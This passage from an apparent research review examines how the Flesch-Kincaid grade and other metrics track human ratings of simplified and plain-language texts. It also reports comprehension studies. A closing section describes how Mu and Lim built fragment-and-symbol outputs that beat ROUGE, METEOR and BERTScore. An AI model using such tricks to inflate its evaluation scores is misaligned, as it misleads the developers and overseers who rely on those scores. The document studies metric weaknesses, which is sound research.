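Kendall's tau uses only the order of the texts. For every pair, the researcher checks whether the metric and the raters put the two texts in the same order. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. Without ties, a tau of 0.08 means agreement on 54% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

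A correlation describes only the kind of text in the sample. If the sample contains no degenerate output, a metric that gives such output top marks loses nothing, and even a few examples make little difference. Suppose that a metric has a correlation of 0.60 with ratings of ordinary outputs. A share p of the sample is degenerate, and each degenerate output scores two standard deviations better than the ordinary average but is rated two standard deviations worse. The correlation over the whole sample is then:

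r = (0.60 − 4p) ÷ (1 + 4p)

| Share of degenerate outputs | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.33 |
| 15% | 0.00 |
| 50% | −0.47 |

A researcher who found a correlation of 0.54 would probably call the metric useful, even though its score is badly wrong for one output in a hundred. If a developer then trained a model on the metric, degenerate outputs would become more common, and the correlation could turn negative. A good correlation therefore cannot rule out gaming, and is less informative than a poor one, which means the metric fails even on ordinary text.

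### Simplified sentences

Alva-Manchego, Scarton and Specia (2021), in *The (Un)Suitability of Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Text Simplification*, collected ratings of 600 simplified Wikipedia sentences, 100 from each of six systems, including Dress-Ls, Hybrid and PBMT-R. Fifteen crowd workers rated each output from 0 to 100 on whether it was easier to understand than the original. The table gives the absolute value of each metric's correlation with these ratings.

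| Metric | All 600 outputs | Lower-rated half | Higher-rated half |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 0.117 | 0.272 | 0.093 |
| SARI | 0.359 | 0.336 | 0.139 |
| BLEU | 0.496 | 0.405 | 0.235 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.617 | 0.512 | 0.287 |

FKGL accounted for just over 1% of the variation in the human ratings. Disagreement among the raters does not explain this weak relationship, since one rater's scores had a rank correlation of 0.607 with the average of the other fourteen. BERTScore tracked the ratings about as closely as a single rater's scores did.

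All four metrics did worse on the higher-rated half. Alva-Manchego and colleagues conclude that a low score is a fairly good sign of a bad simplification, but a high score doesn't reliably indicate a good one. This is a problem for a developer choosing between two decent systems, who needs high scores to be reliable.

FKGL's correlation is much stronger in the lower half than overall, which is odd. One possible explanation is that the correlation has opposite signs in the two halves. Among the worst outputs, the lowest grades may belong to sentences that a system had cut to pieces, so a higher grade would go with a better rating. Among the better outputs, a lower grade may go with a better rating, as it should. If so, the overall figure of 0.117 could even be in the wrong direction. Cardon and Doğruöz reused these outputs and found that those with higher (harder) grades tended to get better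 BLEU scores (r = 0.29), which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

Alva-Manchego and colleagues excluded outputs identical to their inputs, so their study could not test how the metrics score exact copies. They also acknowledge that FKGL is meant for whole documents. Judging it on single sentences is therefore a little unfair, although many developers use it on test sets of single sentences.

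The result also depends on what raters are asked to judge. Alva-Manchego and colleagues reanalysed 1,750 outputs from an earlier study, in which people had rated how much simpler each sentence's structure was, ignoring the difficulty of its words. FKGL's correlation with these ratings was higher, at 0.228. But only 17% of the outputs contained a sentence split, and some of the others got high ratings for deleting text. One system cut a sentence about the city of Jeddah and the duties of Muslim pilgrims to "Jeddah is the principal gateway to Mecca", which received the top rating and also gets a better FKGL score than the original.

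### A thousand other measures

Cardon and Doğruöz tested whether other readability measures would do better. They computed 1,066 features of each text, such as vocabulary variety, word frequency, grammatical complexity and links between sentences, along with eight readability formulas. They did this for the 600 sentences and for 500 simplified Wikipedia paragraphs, which three people had rated on five-point scales. They also measured how much each feature had changed from the original text.

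The strongest correlation with rated simplicity was 0.215 for sentences and 0.298 for paragraphs. Raters tended to find sentences simpler when the system had removed conjunctions, and paragraphs simpler when it had removed words. None of the eight readability formulas was among the ten measures most strongly correlated with simplicity for either sentences or paragraphs.

Even these weak correlations may be exaggerated. If 1,066 independent measures were all unrelated to the ratings, the strongest correlation across 600 sentences would still typically be about 0.13 by chance. Many of the real features overlap, which reduces this effect, but the strongest results still need checking on new texts.

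Some correlations also changed direction between sentences and paragraphs. Sentences that used a wider range of words got higher ratings for meaning preservation (0.23), presumably because they had lost less of the original, while longer paragraphs got lower ratings (−0.43). A developer who picked a measure because it worked on sentences could therefore be misled on paragraphs.

### Smaller models with better grades

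The 600 sentences came from old systems, and some contain errors that current models rarely make. One reads ", the stylebook is updated." *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* (Liu, Nam and colleagues, 2025) argues that such benchmarks are a poor test of metrics for modern output. It also reports that raters barely agreed about simplicity on another older benchmark, with an agreement score of 0.054, where 1 would be perfect.

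Liu and colleagues built a new test from 260 difficult sentences and had four versions of the Llama 3 language model simplify each one. The versions ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). They assumed that larger models would write better simplifications, and checked this by having three language-technology experts rate 80 of the outputs. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.759 with model size.

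FKGL gave the opposite result, with smaller models' simplifications tending to lower the grade more. Like the experts, a panel of seven language models prompted to rate text gave higher scores to the larger models. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but no Llama model, because a model may favour writing from its own family.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. The original sentence says that chemical plants with advanced payment systems need strong cybersecurity to protect their data and transactions. The grades below come from a hand count of the four simplifications.

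| Llama 3 version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 22 | 2 | 37 | 8.55 |
| 3 billion | 26 | 1 | 35 | 10.43 |
| 8 billion | 21 | 1 | 34 | 11.70 |
| 70 billion | 34 | 1 | 46 | 13.63 |

The formula ranked the four models in reverse order of size, with the smallest as the most readable. The smallest model wrote "Using advanced payment systems in factories helps keep the important things safe," which presents the source of the risk as the protection. The largest model got the meaning right and used shorter words, averaging 1.35 syllables compared with the smallest model's 1.68. But it wrote a single 34-word sentence, and that length alone added 13.3 grades to its score.

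The experts rated the overall quality of each simplification, not just how easy it was to read, so some of the smaller models' outputs may really have been easier to read. But developers who compare systems by FKGL usually want to know which one simplifies better, and here they would have chosen the worst.

The judges' success may be slightly inflated because Liu and colleagues compared prompts partly by how well the resulting scores matched model size, the same standard they used in the final comparison. The prompt made a large difference for one judge, whose rank correlation with model size was 0.626 with the main prompt but 0.335 with one that included fewer examples.

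### Plain-language summaries

Summaries for the public are longer than single sentences, so they should suit FKGL better. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) found that FKGL was the most common readability metric in 18 papers on plain-language summarisation. They then tested it on 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. An expert writer wrote some of the summaries, and GPT-3, an early large language model, wrote the others. People had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for how easy it was to read.

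Cachola and colleagues compared eight formulas and five language-model judges with these ratings. The table shows a selection of the results, with signs set so that a positive number means agreement. The intervals were calculated for this report using the standard approximation for 60 independent texts.

| Measure | Pearson's r | Approximate 95% interval | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| FKGL | 0.16 | −0.10 to 0.40 | 0.08 |
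| Flesch Reading Ease | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Coleman-Liau | 0.36 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Dale-Chall | 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Weakest judge (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) | 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Best judge (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters) | 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.71 | 0.35 |

The true intervals are wider because summaries of the same paper are not independent. If the subject is difficult, they all tend to be hard to read. In the extreme case, the ten papers would count as only ten independent texts, and the best judge's interval would run from −0.11 to 0.88. The real uncertainty is somewhere between that and the interval that assumes every summary is independent. The data give little reason to trust FKGL on such summaries, but they are too few to show how much better the judges are than the Dale-Chall formula, which uses sentence length and the share of words missing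 from a list of familiar ones.

Cachola and colleagues also tried three prompts for the judges and reported the results of the best one. With so few summaries, some of that prompt's advantage may be luck.

Reading Ease did better than FKGL, probably because it puts relatively less weight on sentence length. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 180 summaries from the same collection, which a science writer had sorted into three levels of difficulty. The easier summaries had, if anything, slightly longer sentences (tau = −0.15 between sentence length and difficulty).

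One likely reason is that explanations lengthen sentences. Cachola and colleagues quote a summary that introduces acute respiratory distress syndrome and adds that it is "a very serious lung disease", which makes the sentence longer. Raters gave this summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, and all five judges gave it 4 or 4.5. Its FKGL was 13.9, or college level.

### Why acronyms get good grades

A writer can also lower the grade by using an acronym instead of explaining a term. Cachola and colleagues give the example of a medical abstract about glycochenodeoxycholic acid, which it abbreviates to GCDC. Their best judge gave the abstract 1 out of 5, but FKGL put it at grade 10.

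To a program that counts groups of vowels, "GCDC" has none, and such programs usually count a word like this as one syllable. The effect is large in a short invented example:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors measured GCDC in the blood. | 6 | 8 | 2.48 |
| Doctors measured glycochenodeoxycholic acid in the blood. | 7 | 18 | 17.48 |
| Doctors measured GCDC, a bile acid that can damage the liver, in the blood. | 14 | 19 | 5.88 |

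The first two sentences are about equally useless to someone who has never heard of the acid, but their grades differ by 15. Only the third helps, and it scores 3.4 grades worse than the first, which uses the bare acronym. If the program counted "G-C-D-C" as four syllables, as people pronounce it, the first sentence would score 8.38 and lose its advantage.

Along with the acronyms, the headings "Introduction." and "Methodology." in the quoted part probably contribute to the abstract's good grade, because each counts as a one-word sentence.

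### Ten collections of scientific summaries

Cachola and colleagues next scored ten collections of scientific summaries with FKGL and with their best judge. The arXiv collection consists of abstracts that researchers wrote for other researchers.

| Collection | Audience | FKGL | FKGL rank | Judge's score (1 to 5) | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science Journal for Kids | Children | 8.41 | 1 | 4.40 | 1 |
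| arXiv | Experts | 11.53 | 2 | 1.31 | 10 |
| eLife | General | 11.87 | 3 | 3.18 | 5 |
| CDSR (Cochrane) | General | 14.08 | 4 | 3.49 | 2 |
| PubMed | Experts | 14.14 | 5 | 1.99 | 8 |
| Eureka | Journalists | 14.87 | 6 | 3.21 | 4 |
| SciNews | General | 14.98 | 7 | 3.37 | 3 |
| CELLS | General | 15.35 | 8 | 2.23 | 6 |
| PLOS | General | 15.44 | 9 | 2.06 | 7 |
| SciTLDR | Experts | 15.66 | 10 | 1.86 | 9 |

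The judge ranked the three expert collections last. FKGL ranked the arXiv abstracts second, ahead of every collection written for the general public. Nobody collected human ratings for all these texts, but their intended audiences make it fairly clear that the judge's ranking is more accurate.

The arXiv collection accounts for much of the disagreement. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.33, but it rises to 0.68 without arXiv. FKGL's ranking of the other collections is often roughly in line with the judge's, but its ranking of arXiv is very wrong. A developer who used FKGL to choose training data for a plain-language system might pick the worst collection of the ten.

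Some disagreements on single texts are less clear. FKGL gave a grade of 16.47 to a children's summary about artificial leaves that generate electricity, which the judge rated 4 out of 5. Cachola and colleagues suggest that long words such as "harvesting" raised the grade. But the three complete sentences they quote average about 30 words, which is long for a child, so the high grade may be partly justified.

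### Where the formulas do better

Cachola and colleagues limit their conclusions to plain-language summaries and note that most of the traditional formulas came from education, where people used them to assign grade levels to school texts. FKGL came from the Navy, but it also predicts a school grade. The formulas often do much better on texts that people have sorted by school level.

Belem and colleagues compared 23 measures on five English datasets. The table gives Kendall's tau, with signs set so that positive values mean agreement.

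| Texts | Source of the difficulty labels | FKGL | Dale-Chall | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | Level the writer aimed at | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Excerpts from books and Wikipedia | People comparing two texts at a time | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Explanations written by GPT-4 | Raters choosing a school level | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Explanations selected by people | Raters choosing a school level | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
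| School science lessons | School grade | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.60 |

FKGL does worst on the scientific summaries, the kind of text that Cachola and colleagues tested, and at least moderately well on the other four datasets. Dale-Chall clearly outperforms FKGL only on the scientific summaries, and FKGL does much better than Dale-Chall on the school lessons. Replacing FKGL with Dale-Chall therefore makes sense for summaries of research, but not for every kind of text.

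Belem and colleagues ran three versions of the judge, which had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2 among the 23 measures. The best traditional measure, a count of difficult words, had an average rank of 8.6, and FKGL had an average rank of 11.6. For the GPT-4 explanations, even the total number of words (0.46) did better than FKGL, because raters tended to see longer explanations as more advanced.

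The formulas did better in a wider comparison. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, Grossman and Chen (2026) tested ten open models on 14 datasets in six languages. When they asked for a single rating on an arbitrary scale, as an influential earlier study had done, the language-model judge beat the best formula on only six datasets. The averages were almost equal, at 0.595 for the judge and 0.599 for the formula. These averages are only a rough guide, because three of the 14 results are shares of correct choices and the others are correlations. The comparison also slightly favoured the formulas, because Grossman and Chen picked the best one for each dataset after seeing the results.

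They then improved the judge in two ways. Where possible, they gave it the scale and definitions that the human raters had used. They also replaced its single rating with an average weighted by probability. If the model gives a 60% chance to a rating of 3 and 40% to a rating of 4, the text scores 3.4 instead of 3. Finally, they combined the judge with a formula:

Combined score = c × judge's score + (1 − c) × formula's score

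The combination first puts both scores on a common scale, and c is the judge's stated confidence, from 1 to 9, divided by 10. It averaged 0.74 and beat the best formula on all 14 datasets. Most of the gain came from the better prompt and scoring, since the formula added only 0.027. The combined score keeps some of the formula's weaknesses, because a stray full stop would still improve the formula's part.

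One of the 14 datasets comes directly from text simplification. It contains pairs of sentences written by simplification systems, and people chose the simpler sentence in each pair. The best formula matched their choice 55.7% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. The judge with single ratings matched it only 32.4% of the time, largely because it often gave both sentences the same rating and ties counted as errors. The combined score matched it 62.9% of the time.

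### Newer judges and texts at fixed levels

Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, tested five newer open models, including some that reason at length before answering. The texts were already sorted into levels by school grade, age or language proficiency. The table gives rank correlations with those levels. The judge is the version that did best in preliminary tests, a 9-billion-parameter model given one example text for each level.

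| Texts | FKGL | Average sentence length | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela (news rewritten for school grades) | 0.908 | 0.951 | 0.788 |
| OneStopEnglish (news for language learners) | 0.561 | 0.597 | 0.514 |
| WeeBit (texts for ages 7 to 16) | 0.612 | 0.649 | 0.719 |
| Slovene school textbooks | 0.353 | 0.338 | 0.753 |

FKGL's strong performance on Newsela seems to reflect the way Newsela's editors work. They make an article easier partly by shortening its sentences, so average sentence length comes close to measuring what they changed. Thieffry and Martinc point out that OneStopEnglish also consists of rewritten articles, but sentence length does much worse there.

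This result shows that a text's grade falls when skilled editors simplify it. Someone scoring a simplification system can't conclude from this that a program has made a text simpler just because it lowered the grade.

The judge was also unstable. When Thieffry and Martinc ran the same version twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and settings, 23% of its answers changed and the rank correlation moved by 0.122. A formula always gives the same answer for the same program and text. It also takes almost no computation, and anyone can check the arithmetic. These advantages help to explain why Grossman and Chen found 337 papers from 2025 that used readability formulas and only five that used prompted language models.

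All these studies used open models or models that were dated by late 2026, so the strongest current models may well do better as judges. The correlations also come from ordinary text, so they don't measure how easily someone could fool a judge on purpose.

### What "readable" means

Cachola and colleagues offer two explanations for FKGL's poor results. One is that the formula measures the wrong thing. Traditional formulas estimate how much schooling a text requires, but a plain-language summary is meant to give non-expert adults a general understanding of the research. A well-educated adult can read a long sentence and still not understand it if the text doesn't explain the key term.

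The other explanation is that the formula measures even its intended target badly, because syllables are a poor guide to difficulty. Cachola and colleagues think both explanations are true. The results on school texts suggest that the first matters more, since the formula does much better when raters are asked about something closer to what it was built to measure.

The reasons people give for their ratings support a broader definition of readability. Belem and colleagues studied the comments raters wrote when assigning 90 explanations to elementary, high school or graduate level. The most common reason was word choice, which formulas capture in part. But raters often called a text elementary because of its examples and analogies, and they placed texts at the higher levels based on when students learn the topic. FKGL and other formulas that count words and syllables cannot detect a good analogy.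 Adding one will usually make the text longer and may well raise its grade level.

Cardon and Doğruöz argue that research on simplification lacks a clear definition of what it is trying to measure. The studies here support this, since their raters answered different questions. Some judged whether a sentence was easier than the original, and others judged how easy a summary was to read, how good a simplification was overall, or what level of schooling a text suited. A metric can correlate well with the ratings for one question and poorly with those for another, so a correlation with human judgements means little unless the paper also reports what the raters were asked.

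FKGL measures only the length of words and sentences, so it is reasonable not to expect it to follow human ratings of anything broader. But a developer who defends the formula this way cannot also present a lower grade as evidence that the public will find a summary easier.

Human ratings also have limits, because they record how easy a text seems. A rater who gives the GCDC abstract a low rating is probably right, but a reader could rate a smooth summary highly and still misunderstand it. Detecting that misunderstanding requires a test of what readers understood, or a record of how they read, such as eye tracking.

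## Whether a lower score makes a text easier to understand

People who revise a text to lower its Flesch-Kincaid grade assume that difficult texts tend to have long words and sentences, and that shortening the words and sentences makes a text easier. The second claim can be false even if the first is true.

Anderson and Davison describe a study in which Indians and Americans read a letter about an Indian wedding. Only two of its words, "sari" and "dhoti" (a garment for men), would have been new to any of the Americans. A test of those two words would have predicted very well how much each person understood, because all the Indians knew both and few of the Americans knew "dhoti". But the Americans had difficulty because they knew little about Indian weddings. Neither word mattered much in the letter, so replacing them would hardly have helped.

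Long and rare words may likewise predict difficulty because they are common in texts on unfamiliar subjects. In another study that Anderson and Davison cite, Navy personnel who knew a lot about Navy subjects could understand Navy texts with scores five Flesch-Kincaid grades higher than personnel who knew little could.

Shortening a sentence can also remove information. "The patient stopped the tablets because she felt dizzy" has a grade of 5.0. "The patient stopped the tablets. She felt dizzy" has a grade of 2.2, but the dizziness could now be either the reason for stopping or the result of it, and a nurse deciding whether the patient should restart the tablets needs to know which.

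In experiments by Irwin and Pulver, which Anderson and Davison describe, children understood causal links better when a conjunction such as "because" was included, even though it made the sentences longer. Both good and poor readers benefited. Younger children had more trouble when the "because" clause came first, but clause order does not affect the FKGL score.

Even the first claim is less certain than it looks. In one large study of a very wide range of texts, features of the text accounted for 80 to 85% of the variation in difficulty. When other researchers repeated the study with seventh-graders and texts suitable for that grade, the figure was only 20 to 40%. Reading Rockets' *Can Readability Formulas Be Used to Successfully Gauge Difficulty of Reading Materials?* summarises a study in which 360 pupils read six passages aloud, and the eight formulas tested were usually inaccurate.

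### A fall of six grades with almost no gain

Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested the second claim on Navy recruits, who were similar to the readers the Navy had developed FKGL for. They took eight passages from a standard reading test and rewrote each in three ways. In the first version, they replaced 26% of the content words with more common ones. In the second, they turned every sentence into a simple sentence with no more than two phrases. In the third, they did both.

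The researchers followed ordinary advice on plain writing rather than editing mechanically to satisfy the formula, and they added or removed pronouns and connecting words to keep the passages flowing. The average grade fell from 11.5 to 10.1 with easier words, to 7.3 with simpler sentences, and to 5.5 with both.

| Experiment | Recruits | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Study the questions, read the passage, then answer | 60.0% correct with the original words, 63.3% with easier words |
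| 2 | 571 | Answer with the passage in view, under time pressure | Among the weakest readers, 26.0% correct with the original words, 30.7% with easier words |
| 3 | 124 | Fill in every fifth word | No significant effect; 1.5 percentage points between the original and the fully simplified version |
| 4 | 244 | Read the passage, then see the questions and answer from memory | Easier words raised weaker readers' scores by 13%; almost no effect on stronger readers |

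Simplifying the sentences lowered the grade most but did not significantly improve comprehension in any of the four experiments. The tests detected gains of three to five points from easier words, so they should also have detected a large gain from simpler sentences. In the second experiment, the full simplification took the passages from about three grades above the weakest readers' level to about two grades below it. The third experiment used the same kind of fill-in test that Kincaid and colleagues used to derive FKGL.

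The fourth experiment is the best evidence in favour of simplifying. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that easier words help when readers have to organise and remember a whole passage, but not when they are looking for a particular fact. Even here, the grades were a poor guide to the benefit. The version with only the words changed helped most, although its grade had fallen least, and the version with the lowest grade came second. The questions for these two versions also used easier words, which may explain part of the gain.

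Duffy and U'Ren then used the results of the first and fourth experiments to show that FKGL could predict which of the eight passages were easier. Among the original passages, the correlation between grade and correct answers was −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the fourth. Among the fully simplified passages, it was −0.77 and −0.84. Eight passages are too few for precise estimates, and the correlation nearly disappeared when only the words had been changed. Still, results from the same recruits, passages and questions supported the first claim and gave almost no support to the second.

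One of the passages, about Spanish soldiers leaving a city at night, shows how the revisions could make a text harder to follow and change its meaning. In the original, the soldiers pass a heap of bodies "which too plainly told where the strife had been hottest". The fully simplified version mentions the heap and then adds, "Clearly, the battle had been worst there." The reader has to work out that the bodies are the evidence. The simplified version also replaces "the van of the army", meaning the soldiers at the front, with "army look-out", which means someone who keeps watch.

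Earlier experiments had given similar results. Duffy and U'Ren cite one in which simplifying technical material lowered its grade level by 3.5 but had a marginal effect on comprehension in only one of three tests. They accept that simplification can help in extreme cases, where many of the words are unfamiliar to readers and the sentences are very complex.

### Adapted stories and clearer jury instructions

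Davison and Kantor (1982), in *On the Failure of Readability Formulas to Define Readable Texts*, compared four texts for adults with versions adapted for less skilled readers. They analyzed the texts but did not test readers. They concluded that some changes that formulas encourage, such as splitting complex sentences, had made the texts harder. The best adaptations came from people who wrote conscientiously and did not try to fit a formula.

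In *Preferences for and Comprehension of Original and Readability-Adapted Materials*, Green and Olsen (1986) gave 58 second-graders stories from two children's books, either in the original version or in a schoolbook publisher's adaptation. Children who read an original answered 55% of the questions correctly, and those who read an adaptation answered 56% correctly. With so few children, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

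When children compared two versions of a story, 36 thought the original was harder and 18 thought the adaptation was. Most said this was because of the words. They still preferred the original by almost three to two, and many liked its extra detail. One original described how a family turned an apple barrel into a dog house, and its adaptation cut the description to a single sentence.

Other revisions have improved understanding without lowering the grade. Anderson and Davison describe a study in which Beck and colleagues rewrote two school stories to clarify confusing pronouns, unfamiliar ideas and the links between events. Third-graders remembered more of the central points, although the revised stories scored a grade higher on the Fry scale, another readability measure.

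In a study of jury instructions by Charrow and Charrow, shortening words and sentences did not help people remember the instructions, and sometimes made their recall worse. A second set of revisions, aimed at clarity, significantly improved recall. In one original sentence, negligence must "contribute as a proximate cause of the injury". In the clearer version, the plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury, through his own negligence". By a hand count, both full sentences have 17 words and 32 syllables, so both have a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 13.25.

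### Health texts that people rated as easier

Leroy and colleagues (2022) tested a program that highlights difficult words and sentences and suggests simpler ones. A health educator used its suggestions to revise four Wikipedia texts on diseases, including asthma and cirrhosis, and 45 people read a mixture of originals and revisions. Barai, Leroy and Ahmed (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Text and Audio Simplification*, repeated the study with 44 people who listened to the texts.

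The table averages their results for individual questions. Participants answered the same five true-or-false questions before and after each text, and four multiple-choice questions only afterwards.

| Study | Version | Rated ease (1 to 4) | True or false, before | True or false, after | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Original | 2.28 | 60% | 74% | 43% |
| Reading | Simplified | 2.55 | 64% | 78% | 55% |
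| Listening | Original | 2.52 | 54% | 56% | 37% |
| Listening | Simplified | 2.98 | 63% | 66% | 51% |

People rated the simplified texts as easier in both studies. The multiple-choice results suggest that they also understood more. But the true-or-false results show no benefit, because the people who were about to get a simplified text were already ahead by nearly the same margin. (The published figures for one of the earlier study's questions before reading are identical to those for a multiple-choice question, which may be a copying error.)

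The gains were also inconsistent. In each study, results improved significantly on three of the nine questions after the text, but on a different three each time. Much of the multiple-choice gain in the listening study came from one question, on which correct answers rose from 32% to 72%. In the reading study, the simplified text had slightly lowered the score on that question. Barai and colleagues conclude that simplification improved actual comprehension. This is plausible, especially since people also recalled slightly more of the texts' wording, but the benefit seems more reliable in the ratings than in the answers.

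### What eye movements add

In the 2025 study *The Effect of Text Simplification on Reading Fluency and Reading Comprehension*, Gruteke Klein, Shubi and colleagues used eye tracking to measure the effort of 180 native English speakers as they read news articles. Language teachers had simplified the articles using their own judgement, not a formula. Each person read 27 original and 27 simplified paragraphs and answered one question after each.

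In this case, a lower grade did go with slightly better understanding. Average sentence length fell from 20.8 words to 16.9, which alone lowers FKGL by about 1.5 grades. Correct answers rose from 80.0% to 82.4%, and the time spent looking at each word fell from 311 to 299 milliseconds. The shorter sentences may not have caused the improvement, because the teachers had also cut about a fifth of the words, leaving readers with less to remember. In 21% of the paragraphs, however, people spent significantly longer on each word of the simplified version.

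Gruteke Klein and colleagues emphasise that 42% of readers read the simplified paragraphs more fluently, while only 2% understood them better. This difference is partly due to the test. With 27 questions per version, a reader who got 80% right on the originals would need about six more correct answers on the simplified paragraphs for a statistically significant improvement. Four of the 180 readers improved significantly, about as many as expected by chance.

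They also report that readers who scored lowest in comprehension on the original texts gained most from simplification (r = 0.66). But the gain is the simplified score minus the original score, so anyone who was unlucky on the originals would appear to improve. Even two unrelated sets of scores with the same spread would give a correlation of 0.71 between low original scores and gains.

Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues tested readability measures on the same articles in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025). They had data from 638 adults, 278 of whom had learned English as a second language. For each text, they calculated how much a measure's score and the readers' effort changed between the original and the simplified version. A good measure should show the largest improvement where simplification saved the most effort.

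FKGL and five other formulas did poorly on this test. Two commercial systems used in schools also did poorly, as did six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which estimated each text's school grade. The best measure overall was surprisal, which uses a language model to calculate how unexpected each word is in context. Average word length and word frequency also did well.

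Most of the measures, especially the formulas, did better when the researchers compared texts on different subjects than when they compared two versions of the same text. This fits the Navy results. The formulas are better at separating hard texts from easy ones than at showing whether a revision has helped, which is what someone scoring a simplification program needs to know.

### Which evidence should count

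A rewrite should be judged by whether its intended readers can answer questions about the original text after reading only the rewrite. Ratings of ease and eye movements can't reveal missing content. If the hospital sentence stopped after "morning", readers would probably find it easy and read it quickly, but none of them could say when to come back.

A large fall in the grade cannot replace such a test. MediClear, the diabetes program, lowered the average grade on its ten hardest questions from 11.79 to 5.01. Kafle and colleagues describe this as "proportionally greater benefit exactly where source material is most technical". The fall of 6.8 grades is slightly larger than the one in the Navy experiments, where comprehension hardly changed.

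Choosing the lower grade can also mean choosing the less accurate text. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* compared 4,500 computer-generated health summaries, some written under instructions to stay close to the patient's record and preserve its uncertainty. By automatic measures, the instructions made the summaries more faithful to the record but harder to read. A developer who selected prompts by FKGL would have dropped the instructions, even though no patients read the summaries and it is unknown whether the higher grades reflected any real difficulty.

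Comprehension tests can hide differences between versions because, as Duffy and U'Ren note, people can answer many questions on standard reading tests without seeing the passage. Asking the questions both before and after reading, as Barai and colleagues did, shows what people already knew. The questions should be worded the same way for every version. The test conditions should also match how people will use the text, since looking up a dose is a different task from remembering it at home. If readers do equally well with two rewrites on such a test, ratings and reading times are a sensible way to choose between them.

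## Degenerate text that fools other metrics and language-model judges

Tests with real readers take time and money, so a developer who gives up FKGL will probably replace it with another automatic metric. The alternatives are more sophisticated than a formula with two averages, but researchers have achieved high scores on several of them with text that no reader could use.

### Summaries made of fragments

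In *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, Mu and Lim (2022) built a program that writes obviously bad summaries that score well. They used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with short human-written summaries, and attacked ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, the three most popular summarisation metrics at the time.

ROUGE measures how much an output overlaps with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, the score is:

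2 × shared words ÷ (words in the output + words in the reference)

ROUGE-2 uses the same formula with pairs of adjacent words instead of single words. METEOR also counts shared single words, but it accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and it lowers the score when the matching words are scattered.

Suppose the reference summary of the hospital sentence is "Take one tablet each morning and return to the hospital on Monday". The table gives ROUGE scores on a scale of 0 to 100 for three outputs.

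| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow a pill every morning and come back to the hospital on Monday. | 56 | 43 | 56 |
| One tablet each. Return to the. Hospital on Monday and. Take. | 96 | 67 | 78 |
| Monday on hospital the to return and morning each tablet one take. | 100 | 0 | 8 |

ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so the reference written backwards gets a perfect score. The other two versions of ROUGE penalize the reversed text, but they still score the fragments in the second row higher than the good summary in the first. A fragment of three or four words contains several correct word pairs, and each bad join between fragments creates only one incorrect pair.

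Mu and Lim's program produces fragments like these, but without access to the reference. About three-quarters of the words in the human summaries also occur in the article, so Mu and Lim trained a small language model to predict which of the article's words would appear in the summary. A simple rule then copied unbroken runs of those words, longest first, until no run of at least three words remained.

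One output, about the cricketer Kevin Pietersen, includes "Pietersen scored 170 for Surrey in The. Former England star Andrew." It scored higher on every metric than the summary by SimCLS, a leading system of the time, with 56.84 against 55.45 on ROUGE-1 and 47.26 against 40.03 on METEOR.

Mu and Lim found that a single full stop averaged a BERTScore of about 0.892 against ordinary sentences, which they say is better than any existing summariser. The margin is small, since SimCLS averaged 0.8885 on the news summaries, and the two averages may come from different texts. But in the Pietersen example the full stop scored clearly higher, 88.47 to 85.56 on the 0-to-100 scale.

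Mu and Lim do not explain this result. One likely reason is that half of BERTScore depends on finding a good match for each word of the output. The only "word" in this output is the full stop, and nearly every reference contains one. BERTScore values also usually fall in a narrow range. The best and worst real systems in the study are less than 2.5 points apart, so a small advantage is enough to beat them all.

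A full stop was too short to beat all three metrics at once, so Mu and Lim used a genetic algorithm to find longer strings made only of symbols. The algorithm starts with random strings, keeps the ones that score best, and mixes and alters them over many rounds. The researchers fitted a string to one reference, then refitted it to whichever reference it matched worst. After six such fittings, it scored well against almost any summary. They placed the symbols in front of the fragments. ROUGE ignores symbols, and BERTScore uses only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the fragments don't affect its score.

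| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (2017) | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 | 33.1 | 86.44 |
| PNBERT (2019) | 42.69 | 19.60 | 38.85 | 41.2 | 87.73 |
| BART (2020) | 44.16 | 21.28 | 40.90 | 40.5 | 88.62 |
| SimCLS (2021) | 46.67 | 22.15 | 43.54 | 40.5 | 88.85 |
| Symbols and fragments of three or more words | 46.71 | 20.39 | 43.56 | 39.6 | 87.80 |
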